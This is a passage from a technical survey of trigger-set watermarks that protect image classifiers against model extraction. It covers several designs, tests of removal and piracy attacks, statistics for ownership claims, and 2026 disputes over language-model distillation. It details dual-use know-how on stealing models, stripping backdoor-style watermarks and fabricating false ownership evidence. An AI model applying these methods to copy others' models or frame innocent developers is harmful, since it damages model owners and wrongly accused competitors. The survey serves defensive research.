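4. Label all such images with the class to which the unmarked model gives the lowest average probability.

On CIFAR-10, this produced tiles of an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, all labelled "frog". Training adds two terms to the usual classification losses:

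$$\mathcal{L}_{intra} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{inter} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq y_i}\max\left(0,\ m-\lVert f_i-c_j\rVert\right)^2$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the last layer's output for sample *i*, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the centre of class *j* and *m* is a margin. L<sub>intra</sub> pulls each tiled image towards the centre of the frog class, and L<sub>inter</sub> pushes it away from any other centre closer than *m*. The copy's success rate was 82.30% without these terms and 94.61% with them, so the tiled images account for most of the transfer.

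The owner then selects the best triggers. Yang and colleagues extract a practice copy from the victim and keep only the images that the victim and the practice copy call "frog" and an unmarked model does not. From these they take the 2,000 on which the practice copy is most confident, which raised the success rate on the thief's copy to 98.75%. They report a rate of exactly 0% for unmarked models because the selection discards any image that fooled one. In a separate, more informative test on other unmarked models, the rate was 0.06% after ordinary training and 4.50% after training with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. It reached 7.64% on a model carrying a variant of the same watermark with other classes. All three rates are well below the 20% they require to claim ownership.

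The table compares copies of CIFAR-10 models made by three extraction attacks. JBDA starts from a few training images and perturbs them to create more queries, Knockoff picks queries from a large public collection, and DFME trains a generator to produce them. The DeepTracer victim model had 85.59% accuracy.

| Attack and labels | Accuracy of the DeepTracer copy | DeepTracer success rate | MEA-Defender success rate |
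|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA, soft | 66.32% | 82.05% | 80.12% |
| JBDA, hard | 57.98% | 77.10% | 54.50% |
| Knockoff, soft | 75.87% | 98.75% | 92.15% |
| Knockoff, hard | 67.01% | 74.70% | 36.17% |
| DFME, soft | 25.85% | 100.00% | 38.29% |
| DFME, hard | 16.69% | 97.15% | 17.02% |

DeepTracer's advantage is clearest with hard labels. The DFME rows deserve little weight because a ten-class model with 17% accuracy is too inaccurate to sell. When Mei and colleagues ran DFME on their own CIFAR-10 models, the copies had 85% to 89% accuracy.

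A watermark's survival also depends on how many queries the thief makes. The DeepTracer watermark reached only 31.45% in the copy with 200,000 queries, but was above 90% with a million or more. The thief in Xiao and colleagues' experiments made 25,000. DeepTracer may therefore be weakest against a thief who needs few queries.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the watermark in stolen weights survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) and transfer to a new task. The most damaging form of fine-tuning, which resets the last layer and retrains the whole network, still left 56.70% of the watermark on CIFAR-100.

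Two further tests on copies each resemble part of boundary perturbation. In the first, the thief knew that the triggers were four-picture tiles, built tiles from random classes, labeled them at random and fine-tuned the copy on them. More than 40% of the watermark remained. When the thief also knew the four source classes, 27.10% remained, still above the 20% threshold. In the second, the thief fine-tuned the copy on images altered by the fast gradient method, with steps of up to 1.0, and the success rate stayed above 80%. The figures for this second test are the same, to the second decimal, as those for an unrelated test of different loss functions, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

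DeepTracer still relies on wrong labels, and the removal attacks that Yang and colleagues list do not include boundary perturbation.

### Rehearsing the theft

Sharing features with the main task makes transfer more likely, but the owner finds out how well it worked only after training. T2S, short for "tuning to survive", makes transfer the training goal. Mei and colleagues train the victim alongside a simulated copy. The simulated copy starts as an unmarked model with weights θ<sub>S</sub>, and in each round it takes one step towards the victim's answers on ordinary training pictures:

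$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{KD}(\theta_T,\theta_S)}{\partial \theta_S}$$

θ<sub>T</sub> are the victim's weights, λ is the step size and L<sub>KD</sub> is the KL divergence between the two models' answers. The owner then measures the simulated copy's error on the trigger set, L<sub>WM</sub>, and works out how a change in the victim would have reduced it:

$$\nabla_{\theta_T}\mathcal{L}_{WM} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_S'}\mathcal{L}_{WM}$$

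The factor in brackets contains a second derivative of L<sub>KD</sub>, since θ<sub>S</sub>′ already contains a first one. In a simple case, the victim outputs *tx*, the copy outputs *sx* and the copy's loss is half the squared difference. For *x* = 1, λ = 0.1, *s* = 0 and *t* = 2, one step changes *s* to 0.2. With *t* = 3, it would change *s* to 0.3. If a larger *s* would fit the trigger set better, the owner therefore raises *t*, although the copy is never trained on a trigger. A second loss, with a weight of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, keeps such changes from spoiling accuracy on ordinary pictures.

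SSW, an earlier method by Tan and colleagues (2023), also simulates a copy, but uses the copy's errors to adjust the triggers. Adjusted triggers may start to produce the watermark labels in unmarked models too, so SSW needs separately trained unmarked models to check for this. T2S does not change its triggers. By default they are 500 pictures with an added pattern that an unmarked model associates with trucks, all labelled "frog".

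The table gives the success rate on copies made with Knockoff, for soft labels before the slash and hard labels after it.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text logo | 1.20% / 0.00% | 34.69% / 0.00% | 1.07% / 0.00% |
| EWE | 15.00% / 0.60% | 50.76% / 3.62% | 43.76% / 10.37% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 89.60% / 72.40% | 92.73% / 34.75% | 89.28% / 88.02% |
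| T2S | 99.87% / 97.56% | 95.42% / 68.68% | 93.93% / 90.40% |

With hard labels, the two methods that don't simulate model extraction never exceed 11%. The ablation gives even stronger evidence that the simulation helps. With soft labels on CIFAR-10, adding it raised the result on the copy from 3.73% to 99.87% for the default triggers, from 31.30% to 99.73% for mixed pictures in the style of MEA-Defender, and from 52.33% to 94.47% for out-of-domain pictures.

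These tests favour T2S because the thief queries with the victim's own training images and usually trains the same architecture, as does the thief that T2S simulates. Mei and colleagues also varied the query images and the architecture in tests with soft labels. Watermark success stayed above 94% for every query set, but fell to 80.53% when a vision transformer copied the CIFAR-10 model. It is an open question how well T2S works when the thief differs from the simulated one and also gets only hard labels.

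A thief who has the correct labels can weaken the watermark more. Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the victim's soft labels and the correct labels, as a company might when compressing its own model. On CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy fell to 73.87%, with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points across runs. The watermark is still easy to detect on average, but thieves often have some labelled data, and the main extraction tests assume they have none.

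Training uses a lot of memory because it computes second derivatives. One pass over CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB, or 137 seconds and 17.6 GB with batches ten times larger. Rehearsal takes only a few passes, but it must start from trained models. When it started from random weights, the victim model's accuracy stalled at 36.47%.

T2S is a sample-level watermark that uses wrong labels, and its designers tested removal only lightly. They tried a second extraction, quantisation and pruning on copies, none of which removed the watermark while keeping the model useful. They tried only compression on the victim's own weights. They report no fine-tuning, unlearning or boundary-perturbation attacks.

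### Compression as the trigger

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, spread the trigger over the whole picture and make it almost invisible. They use the main step of JPEG compression. The owner splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients *F*, which describe anything from its average brightness to its finest detail. The owner then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step *Q* and converts the block back:

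$$F_q = \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{F}{Q}\right)\times Q$$

At the quality setting of 90 that ComMark uses, *Q* is a fifth of the entry in the standard JPEG table. For an entry of 60, *Q* is 12, so a coefficient of 23 becomes 24 and a coefficient of 5 becomes 0. Fine detail tends to vanish because it mostly has small coefficients and large values of *Q*. On CIFAR-10, the compressed images differ from the originals by a root mean square of about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255.

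The owner compresses 10% of the training pictures and gives them all one label. Training also includes cropped, blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted copies of both the compressed and uncompressed pictures, with their labels unchanged. This teaches the model to recognise the trigger after distortion and to ignore other kinds of damage. Of these, WebP, another image format, set off the watermark most often, on 18.99% of CIFAR-10 pictures. As in DeepTracer, a similarity loss pulls samples with the same label together.

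The model gives the enforced label to over 99% of pictures compressed in ComMark's way, and JPEG is the usual format for photographs. Because compression is the trigger, a customer of the owner who uploads a photograph saved with similar settings might get the enforced label.

ComMark's reported success rates on copies are high, but many of the copies are nearly useless. For a traffic-sign model, Knockoff produced copies with success rates of 100% and accuracies of 4.69% and 3.74%. A broken network that always answers with the enforced class would also score 100%, so these figures don't show whether the watermark survived. The best evidence is for CIFAR-10 with soft labels. Copies made with CIFAR-10 queries had 77.57% accuracy and a success rate of 98.13%, while the victim had 88.12% accuracy. (Another table lists the copies' accuracy as 88.12%, probably the victim's figure entered by mistake.)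 Copies made with CIFAR-100 queries had 72.32% accuracy and a success rate of 98.93%.

It is also unclear why the watermark transfers to the stolen model. The thief's CIFAR-10 queries are not compressed, and the victim model should label them correctly. Yang and colleagues credit the global spread of the pattern and the similarity loss, but neither explains how the stolen model would learn a rule about compression from correct labels on uncompressed images.

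The evidence that ComMark survives in stolen weights is limited. ComMark kept 98.10% under fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but this fine-tuning changed only the last layer, which Min and colleagues showed can leave a backdoor almost intact. The other removal attacks Yang and colleagues tested were pruning and quantisation. They did not test boundary perturbation, which was designed for triggers like ComMark's, where each is an ordinary picture with a tiny alteration and a wrong label.

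### Narrowing the trigger

SEW (specificity-enhanced watermarking) addresses a thief who has the weights and reconstructs the trigger. The thief doesn't need the exact trigger, because a network that has learned a 6-by-6-pixel patch will usually respond to many similar patches, and unlearning any of these can also remove the response to the original. Huang and colleagues' *Information Asymmetry Game* likewise starts from the owner's advantage of knowing the trigger when the thief does not, which a working substitute would eliminate.

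Qiu and colleagues measure how loosely a watermark responds by adding random noise to the trigger and finding the level σ at which the model hesitates between the enforced class and its closest rival:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \eta\left(f(x_t+\epsilon_\sigma)_{y_t} - \max_{j\neq y_t} f(x_t+\epsilon_\sigma)_j\right)$$

*x<sub>t</sub>* is a trigger sample with enforced label *y<sub>t</sub>*, ε<sub>σ</sub> is noise with standard deviation σ, and η is a step size. While the enforced class leads, the bracket is positive and σ grows. σ stops changing when the two classes tie. A small final σ means that a patch works only if it is very close to the original.

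To lower σ, the owner also trains on "cover" samples, which carry a noisy version of the patch and keep their true labels. With noise at 0.01, the cover samples were so close to the real triggers that the watermark's success rate fell to 53%, while noise at 1.0 hardly narrowed the response. SEW therefore recalibrates the noise every 100 training steps to about the level that ordinary pictures tolerate.

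On CIFAR-10, σ fell from 0.3569 to 0.0364, which Qiu and colleagues calculate leaves roughly 10<sup>107</sup> times fewer possible substitutes. The factor is so large mainly because the patch has 108 values, and in 108 dimensions just halving σ reduces the count by a factor of about 10<sup>32</sup>.

SEW helped the patch watermark survive attacks that reconstruct triggers. After Neural Dehydration, 2.67% of the patch watermark remained without SEW and 98.67% with it. Two other attacks of this kind, MOTH and FeatureRE, left 7.67% and 8.00% without SEW and about 98% with it. The models lost between 0.6 and 2.1 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning and pruning damaged the watermark only at settings that also ruined the model.

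But specificity alone does not explain robustness. ISSBA, a backdoor that gives every image its own invisible trigger, had a σ of 0.0371, almost the same as SEW's, but Neural Dehydration cut the watermark to 4.33%. Namba and Sakuma's watermark had a σ of 0.1138, about three times as high, and stayed at 88.67%. Qiu and colleagues point to other protective features in some older designs. The cover samples may also help in ways that σ does not measure.

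SEW also brings the decision boundary closer to the triggers, whereas the margin-based watermark pushes it away. Lee and colleagues' results suggested that distance helps. The patch still has a wrong label. Qiu and colleagues deliberately exclude extraction from their tests, and they don't test boundary perturbation either.

### Triggers that the model gets right

Zhu and colleagues use triggers with correct labels instead of wrong ones. The triggers are pictures that ordinary models misclassify, and the owner trains the victim model to classify them correctly. An unmarked model would get most of them wrong, so the correct answers serve as the watermark.

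A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small cleaning steps, generates the triggers. The owner asks it for a picture of class *c* and nudges the picture at each step τ towards something that a classifier *f* gets wrong:

$$x_\tau \leftarrow x_\tau + \xi\,\nabla_{x_\tau}H\left(c, f(x_\tau)\right)$$

*H* is the classification loss for the true class, and ξ sets the size of the nudge. The owner can also adjust the starting noise and the final image. The diffusion model keeps the result recognisable as class *c*, while the nudges make it hard to classify.

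As with frontier stitching, the owner risks accusing a good independent model of theft. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep a control set of similar pictures that the watermarked model still gets wrong. The evidence is the suspect's accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the controls. An unusually robust independent model should do well on both sets, so the difference should be small.

To help the watermark survive extraction, the owner trains the victim with a loss that keeps its answers stable when a patch of the picture is missing. The owner also softens the probabilities that the service returns by dividing the logits by a temperature. For example, the logits (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, but at a temperature of 2 they give 67%, 24% and 9%. The thief's copy then learns more about the classes that came second and third, but only if it is trained on soft labels.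 To protect against thieves who have the weights, the owner also trains the victim so that small changes to the weights do not erase the watermark.

Zhu and colleagues argue against wrong labels partly by testing a deliberately crude watermark. They relabelled ordinary pictures from one CIFAR-100 class as another and trained the model on them very often. Copies kept this watermark better than any of the published designs in the comparison, and overall accuracy fell by only about one point. In the extreme case, though, the model could no longer recognise the source class at all, and that class is a hundredth of the test set. Zhu and colleagues suspect that other durable watermarks survive because they do milder damage of the same kind.

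They also measured how easily two attacks could fool the marked models on ImageNette. One applies the same change of up to 200 pixels to every picture, and the other finds a separate change of up to 50 pixels for each picture.

| Model | Accuracy | Fooled by one shared change | Fooled by a change for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.32% | 2.44% | 32.36% |
| EWE | 95.92% | 83.20% | 84.76% |
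| MEA-Defender | 87.92% | 67.08% | 80.08% |
| Margin-based | 89.80% | 12.28% | 38.88% |
| Correct labels | 98.00% | 2.52% | 21.20% |

EWE and MEA-Defender make a model much easier to fool, but the correctly labelled triggers do not. This matters to an owner whose model faces hostile users as well as thieves. The margin-based watermark has a smaller effect, which suggests that the harm depends on the design as well as on wrong labels.

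Zhu and colleagues report that their watermark also resists removal better than leading earlier designs. They published before Xiao and colleagues' attack, so they could not test against it. The attack also assumes that triggers have wrong labels, and the triggers in Zhu and colleagues' watermark do not.

### Marking the answers

The remaining premise is that the victim's answers contain no trace of the watermark. An owner who runs the model as a service can add one without changing the model. DAWN (Szyller et al., 2021) returns wrong labels for a randomly chosen subset of queries and records those queries with their wrong labels. A thief who trains on the answers learns these mistakes, so the thief's own mislabeled queries become the trigger set.

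*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an account of how ordinary watermarks carry over to a stolen copy. A model watermarked with MEA-Defender gives pictures that somewhat resemble a trigger a little extra probability for the enforced class, and the extra grows with the resemblance. A thief who receives the probabilities can train a copy that learns this pattern from ordinary pictures, so the copy also assigns the triggers to the enforced class.

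Neural Honeytrace reproduces the slope by calculation. The owner registers a set of mixed pictures as watermarks and leaves the model as it is. For each query, the service then does the following:

1. It compares the query's last-layer representation with those of the registered pictures and turns the distance into a similarity *s* between 0 and 1.
2. If the model is at least 95% sure of its answer, the service replaces *s* with *s*². This protects ordinary customers, whose pictures usually get confident answers.
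3. It mixes the logits *z* with typical logits of the watermark class, *z<sub>ref</sub>*:

$$z_{mix} = (1-s^{\alpha})\,z + s^{\alpha}\,z_{ref}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

4. With probability *s<sup>β</sup>*, where β is also above 1, it returns the watermark class outright.

With α = 2, a similarity of 0.3 gives the watermark class a weight of 9%, and a similarity of 0.9 gives it 81%. The random flips in the last step are for thieves who see only hard labels. A thief can learn little from one flip, but across thousands of queries, labels flip more often when similarity is higher, and the copy learns that pattern.

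Xu and colleagues explain the difficulty with hard labels through information theory. A message gets through reliably only if it fits within the channel's capacity. With ten equally likely classes, a hard label carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, and they argue that naming the class uses all of it, leaving no room for a watermark. This is too strong as a general rule, since copies of T2S models learned 97.56% of the watermark from hard labels alone. The thief's labels need not all be correct, and a few wrong ones can carry the watermark. Neural Honeytrace itself relies on this when it flips labels.

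In some tests, the thief tries to remove the watermark from the model's answers. In a smoothing attack, for instance, the thief queries several altered versions of each picture and averages the results. The table gives success rates on copies of CIFAR-10 models. The first three rows use Knockoff queries, and the last row covers all ten combinations of query method and attack. For DAWN, Xu and colleagues assume that half of all queries come from the thief.

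| Thief's method | DAWN | EWE | MEA-Defender | Neural Honeytrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 49.11% | 39.90% | 61.80% | 65.00% |
| Smoothing | 6.45% | 2.10% | 15.60% | 68.80% |
| Hard labels only | 49.44% | 8.90% | 40.80% | 47.80% |
| Lowest of ten tests | 6.45% | 2.10% | 11.60% | 36.60% |

DAWN does slightly better than Neural Honeytrace with hard labels, but smoothing nearly erases DAWN's watermark. Neural Honeytrace's main advantage is in the worst case. Its lowest rate on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes, was 25.6%, against 4.0% for MEA-Defender. Xu and colleagues estimate that the owner would need 590 queries to prove ownership instead of 24,156. Their printed formula gives about twice both numbers, so the ratio is unchanged.

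The owner can change or withdraw such a watermark without retraining, but it protects only the service. Anyone who steals the weights gets an unmarked model, an objection Zhu and colleagues raise to marking answers in general. The mark still consists of wrong labels on the registered pictures and on some queries. Xu and colleagues list attacks that change how the thief queries the service, cleans the answers or trains on them, but none that perturbs the decision boundaries of a finished copy.

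### Looking for learned features

Instead of relying on a secret set of answers, an owner can look for features that a copy would have learned only from the victim. *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) does this by repainting a few training pictures in a distinctive artistic style without changing their labels. A model that learned from these pictures, or from another model that had, should process the style differently from a model trained independently. The owner trains a second classifier to recognise that difference in a suspect model's gradients, which requires access to the suspect's weights. A later version, MOVE, adds a test that uses only the suspect's answers.

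The tests covered several kinds of theft, including stolen weights and extraction. The approach avoids wrong labels, but its evidence depends on a trained classifier, whose errors the owner has to measure. The work predates boundary perturbation by four years.

Qiu and colleagues mention a newer approach by Shao and colleagues (2024) that hides a multi-bit message in feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. The owner reads the message from these scores, so the predictions can stay correct.

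### The designs side by side

| Design | Relies on wrong labels | Thefts it addresses | Tested against boundary perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer | Yes | Extraction and stolen weights | No, only against related attacks |
| T2S | Yes | Extraction; stolen weights only under compression | No |
| ComMark | Yes | Extraction and stolen weights, with weak fine-tuning | No |
| SEW | Yes | Stolen weights | No |
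| Zhu and colleagues' correct-label triggers | No | Extraction and stolen weights | No, published earlier |
| DAWN and Neural Honeytrace | Yes, in the service's answers | Extraction | Not among the listed attacks |
| Embedded external features | No | Extraction and stolen weights | No, published earlier |

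## What a surviving watermark proves about ownership

An owner who accuses someone of copying a model must show that an independently trained model would not match the suspect model's success rate on the trigger set, and researchers use different thresholds for this. Even a very high rate cannot show who copied the model or whether the accuser prepared the trigger set honestly.

### When a watermark counts as removed

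Lukas and colleagues estimated a fixed threshold for each watermark and dataset because the papers they surveyed gave no method for choosing one. For each scheme, they generated 100 random trigger sets and measured the success rates of 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models or 20 unmarked ImageNet models on them. They modelled the results with a normal distribution and set the threshold so that an unmarked model should exceed it only 5% of the time. They call a watermark retained if its success rate is above the threshold and removed if it is below.

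| Watermark | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| EWE | 5.18% | 16.38% |
| Logo | 7.17% | 0.18% |
| Abstract images | 15.04% | 0.66% |
| Noise | 48.67% | 2.29% |
| Frontier stitching | 53.30% | 71.64% |

With a success rate of 25% on CIFAR-10, the EWE watermark therefore counts as retained and the noise watermark counts as removed. On ImageNet, both would count as retained at that rate.

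Shafieinejad and colleagues compare the suspect with random labelling. For a trigger set *T* and *K* classes, they call a watermark fully removed when

$$\text{matches} - \frac{|T|}{K} \le \varepsilon\,|T|$$

With 100 trigger samples, ten classes and ε = 0.05, a watermark counts as fully removed if at most 15 samples match. The verification rule applies the same limit to mismatches, so at least 85 samples must match. A model with 25 matches therefore fails verification even though its watermark is not fully removed. The term |*T*|/*K* is meant to discount lucky matches, but the printed rule subtracts it from the mismatches, which makes verification easier.

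Jia and colleagues base an ownership claim on whether the owner can reject the hypothesis that the suspect model is unmarked. If unmarked models return the watermark label 10% of the time, 30 queries are enough to support a claim against a suspect that returns it 25% of the time.

Low rates are just as ambiguous. WRK left 8.75% of the EWE watermark in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim. That is above Lukas and colleagues' threshold for EWE but no better than guessing, so the watermark did not survive under the other two definitions. Thresholds also don't transfer between implementations. Xiao and colleagues' unmarked models gave the enforced label to 17.53% of EWE trigger samples on average, more than three times Lukas and colleagues' estimated threshold. A judge who used that threshold would wrongly conclude that every one of those unmarked models was stolen.

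### How many queries a claim takes

Suppose an innocent model matches a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of the trigger samples and the suspect matches a share *p*. In *n* queries, the innocent model produces *np*<sub>0</sub> matches on average, with a standard deviation of √(*np*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)). A one-sided test at the 5% level requires the suspect to exceed that average by 1.645 standard deviations. Setting *np* equal to this limit and solving for *n* gives

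$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\; p_0(1-p_0)}{(p-p_0)^2}$$

For *p* = 25% and *p*<sub>0</sub> = 10%, the result is 2.706 × 0.09 / 0.0225, or about 11 queries. The owner actually needs about 30, because the normal approximation is poor for small samples. With 11 queries, for example, an innocent model gets three or more matches about 9% of the time, so the owner would need at least four matches, but a suspect model with a 25% match rate averages only 2.75.

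Replacing the 10% with the 17.53% that Xiao and colleagues measured for EWE raises the number of queries needed to about 70. The 17.53% is an average over five training runs, which differed from it by up to 2.45 points. To allow for an innocent model at the top of that range, just under 20%, an owner would need about 170 queries.

These figures are for an owner with average luck, who would succeed only about half the time. To have a 95% chance of exposing a copy with a 25% watermark success rate, the owner needs about 65 queries if innocent models match 10% of the time and about 320 if they match 17.53% of the time. A pattern watermark can supply enough trigger samples for either case, but the margin-based watermark has only ten and CFW on CIFAR-10 has 150.

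More queries don't help if the assumed false rate is wrong. Jia and colleagues set it to random chance and call this a conservative upper limit, because they often saw much lower rates. Suppose an owner follows them and assumes 10%, but innocent models match 17.53% of the time. After about 43 queries, the test has roughly an even chance of flagging an innocent model as stolen, and each further batch makes a false accusation more likely. The owner therefore has to measure the false rate, preferably on many unmarked models, since two innocent models can differ by several points.

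The calculations above assume by default that the accused is innocent. Xiao and colleagues instead describe verification as a test whose default hypothesis is that the model carries the watermark. Taken literally, this puts the burden of proof on the accused, because a few inconclusive queries would leave that default in place.

### Claims against innocent models

A significance test protects innocent developers from chance matches, but not from an accuser who picks trigger samples to incriminate them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how an accuser can do this. An image slightly altered to fool one network often fools others trained for the same task. A dishonest developer can therefore find altered images that many independent models misclassify in the same way and register them as a "watermark". A competitor's model released later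 will often make the same mistakes, even if the competitor copied nothing.

The accuser needs data similar to the competitor's training data but does not need access to the competitor's model, which may not exist yet. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested five of them: Adi and colleagues' abstract images, EWE, DAWN and two fingerprinting methods. Fingerprinting identifies a model by behaviour it already has, so the owner does not alter its training. The false claims succeeded against all five schemes, on models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

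Raising the decision threshold makes such claims harder, but it also helps thieves. Liu and colleagues describe three ways for a judge to set it: the highest rate among independent models, the lowest rate among extracted copies, or the average of both groups. On CIFAR-10, unmarked models assign one of CFW's two accepted labels to about 12% of its samples, and MExMI copies do so for about 94%. The three methods would give thresholds of around 15%, 93% and 53%, respectively. After WRK, a copy scores 79.33%, so it would count as stolen under the first and third methods but not the second.

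In Liu and colleagues' account, the judge sets one threshold for all claims in advance, using a trigger set that the judge has made honestly. The judge cannot tell from this threshold whether a particular accuser's samples fool every model, including independent ones. The judge could probably detect such samples by running them on several newly trained independent models, but would have to train or keep those models for each task.

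Fingerprints have the same problem. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an attack in which a developer registers a fingerprint that transfers to other people's models. Against three methods that compare models by their outputs, the attack made independent models look about as similar to the developer's model as models derived from it, or more similar.

CFW uses unaltered photographs, but a dishonest accuser could still make a false ownership claim by collecting pictures that most networks happen to put in one class. CFW's scatter requirement would rule this out, but the owner runs that check, so a judge would have to repeat it.

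### Commitments and timestamps

The usual protection against invented evidence is to make the owner fix it early. Before release, the owner computes a cryptographic commitment to the model, the trigger samples and their labels. This is a short string that reveals nothing about its contents but that the owner cannot later match to different contents. The owner posts it somewhere that records the date, such as a public bulletin board. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitment and the judge makes four checks:

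1. The owner's model gives the enforced labels.
2. The suspect model gives them often enough.
3. The commitment matches the evidence.
4. The owner's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

Commitments and timestamps together defeat forgery, in which someone takes an existing model and recovers its watermark, adds a new one, or searches for inputs that look like one. The forger needs the model first, so the forged evidence has a later date than the owner's. Liu and colleagues note that most descriptions of watermarking schemes omit timestamps, and some omit commitments too.

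The same precaution does not stop the false claims described above, because the accuser prepares the evidence before the innocent model exists, so the evidence really does have the earlier date. Liu and colleagues included timestamps in their attack setting for this reason.

For CFW, the commitment should also specify the second label that counts towards label clustering. To use the commitment, the owner has to open it, and a suspect who then sees the trigger samples can train the model to answer them differently. An owner who expects more than one dispute therefore needs more than one trigger set.

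### A rival watermark in the same model

A thief accused of stealing a model can also plant a second watermark in it and claim to be its owner. Xiao and colleagues call this a piracy attack and tested it on CIFAR-10, giving the rival watermark either CFW's label or a different one. The table shows label clustering for both watermarks.

| Rival's label | Model | Accuracy | Rival watermark | CFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
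| Same as CFW | Victim | 90.79% | 62.50% | 100.00% |
| Same as CFW | Copy | 87.14% | 57.60% | 97.70% |
| Different | Victim | 90.69% | 10.00% | 100.00% |
| Different | Copy | 86.85% | 32.00% | 92.70% |

CFW stayed at or above 92.70% throughout. The rival watermark reduced the victim model's accuracy by about 2.5 points, slightly more than the two-point loss that Xiao and colleagues allow in their removal tests.

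The result is less reassuring for the owner when the rival watermark uses the same label, because its 62.50% rate is far above chance and would support an ownership claim by itself. A judge would need the dates to decide between two working watermarks. With a different label, the rival watermark's rate on the victim model was only 10%, half the 20% expected from guessing, so this version hardly tests competing watermarks. A thief who trained longer or used a sample-level pattern might plant a stronger watermark.

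Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend timestamping the model, the samples and the verifier on a trusted platform, for instance by uploading them privately to an open-source repository. This counters piracy because the thief's timestamp must be later than the owner's. They cite Liu and colleagues as their source for the piracy attack, but the false-claim attack that Liu and colleagues describe is different. Timestamps do not stop it, and the rival-watermark test does not cover it.

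### From small classifiers to language models

The evidence that a watermark can survive both extraction and removal comes from classifiers of moderate size. Xiao and colleagues trained CFW on 50,000 small images for each of the two CIFAR tasks, 9,469 larger images for ImageNette, 560,000 encyclopedia texts and about 105,000 recordings of spoken words. None of these tasks has more than 20 classes, and the experiments ran on a workstation with two graphics cards. Lukas and colleagues worked with the full ImageNet, but they tested older watermarks. Training an unmarked model on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images took 100 hours, compared with one hour for CIFAR-10.

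A match is stronger evidence when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes, an unmarked model that matches the watermark labels only by chance has about a 3% chance of producing even one match in 30 queries. But more classes may also make the watermark harder to embed. Jia and colleagues found that EWE is sensitive to the number of classes, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the representations.

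Much of the method used for classifiers has no direct counterpart in a language model, which writes text of any length instead of choosing one of *K* classes. There is no guessing rate of 1/*K*, no second label to predict, and no boundary between two classes that describes what the model does. An owner could still train a language model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret prompt. A model trained independently would almost never produce a long reply of this kind by chance, so a few matches might be convincing. Experiments on small classifiers cannot settle whether the reply would survive extraction, in which a copy is trained on the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

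Copying can also happen indirectly. People publish chatbots' answers online, and a developer who collects text from the web may train on them without querying the original model. A company may also buy a model without knowing that the seller copied it. In either case the watermark could show where the behaviour came from, but not that the current holder took it.

### Public disputes over copied models

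The best-known accusations of copying in 2026 concern the distillation of language models, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Companies often use distillation to compress their own models, but it works much like extraction when the outputs come from someone else's model.

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, the company made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, involving 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

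Usage records of this kind can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale and hid behind false accounts, but not which model was trained on those answers. A trigger set would test the finished model but would not show who queried the original, so an owner with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build its model Kimi K3. AI researchers objected that officials had given no justification (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, which would leave 15 days to train a new frontier model.

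The dates are a reasonable argument against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's answers. They are a weaker argument against the broader accusation, because it included other US models and a developer can add distilled data late in training. But the burden of proof was on the accusers, and a match between Kimi K3 and a registered trigger set would have been far more specific evidence than an official's post on X.

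Within days, Beijing in turn accused US companies of training on examples from Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). By September, the US accusations extended to several Chinese companies, Kobie reported in *What is AI distillation?* (2026). Trigger-set watermarks do not seem to have played a part in any of these disputes.

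Proof of copying might not settle a dispute over ownership. Some researchers quoted by Shen argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, raises the same question about Anthropic's complaint, since learning from answers that have no copyright may not be infringement. A watermark could show that a competitor's model was trained on Claude's answers, but a court would still have to decide whether that was unlawful. Creating thousands of fraudulent accounts might be unlawful in itself, but the evidence for that is in the provider's records, not in a watermark.
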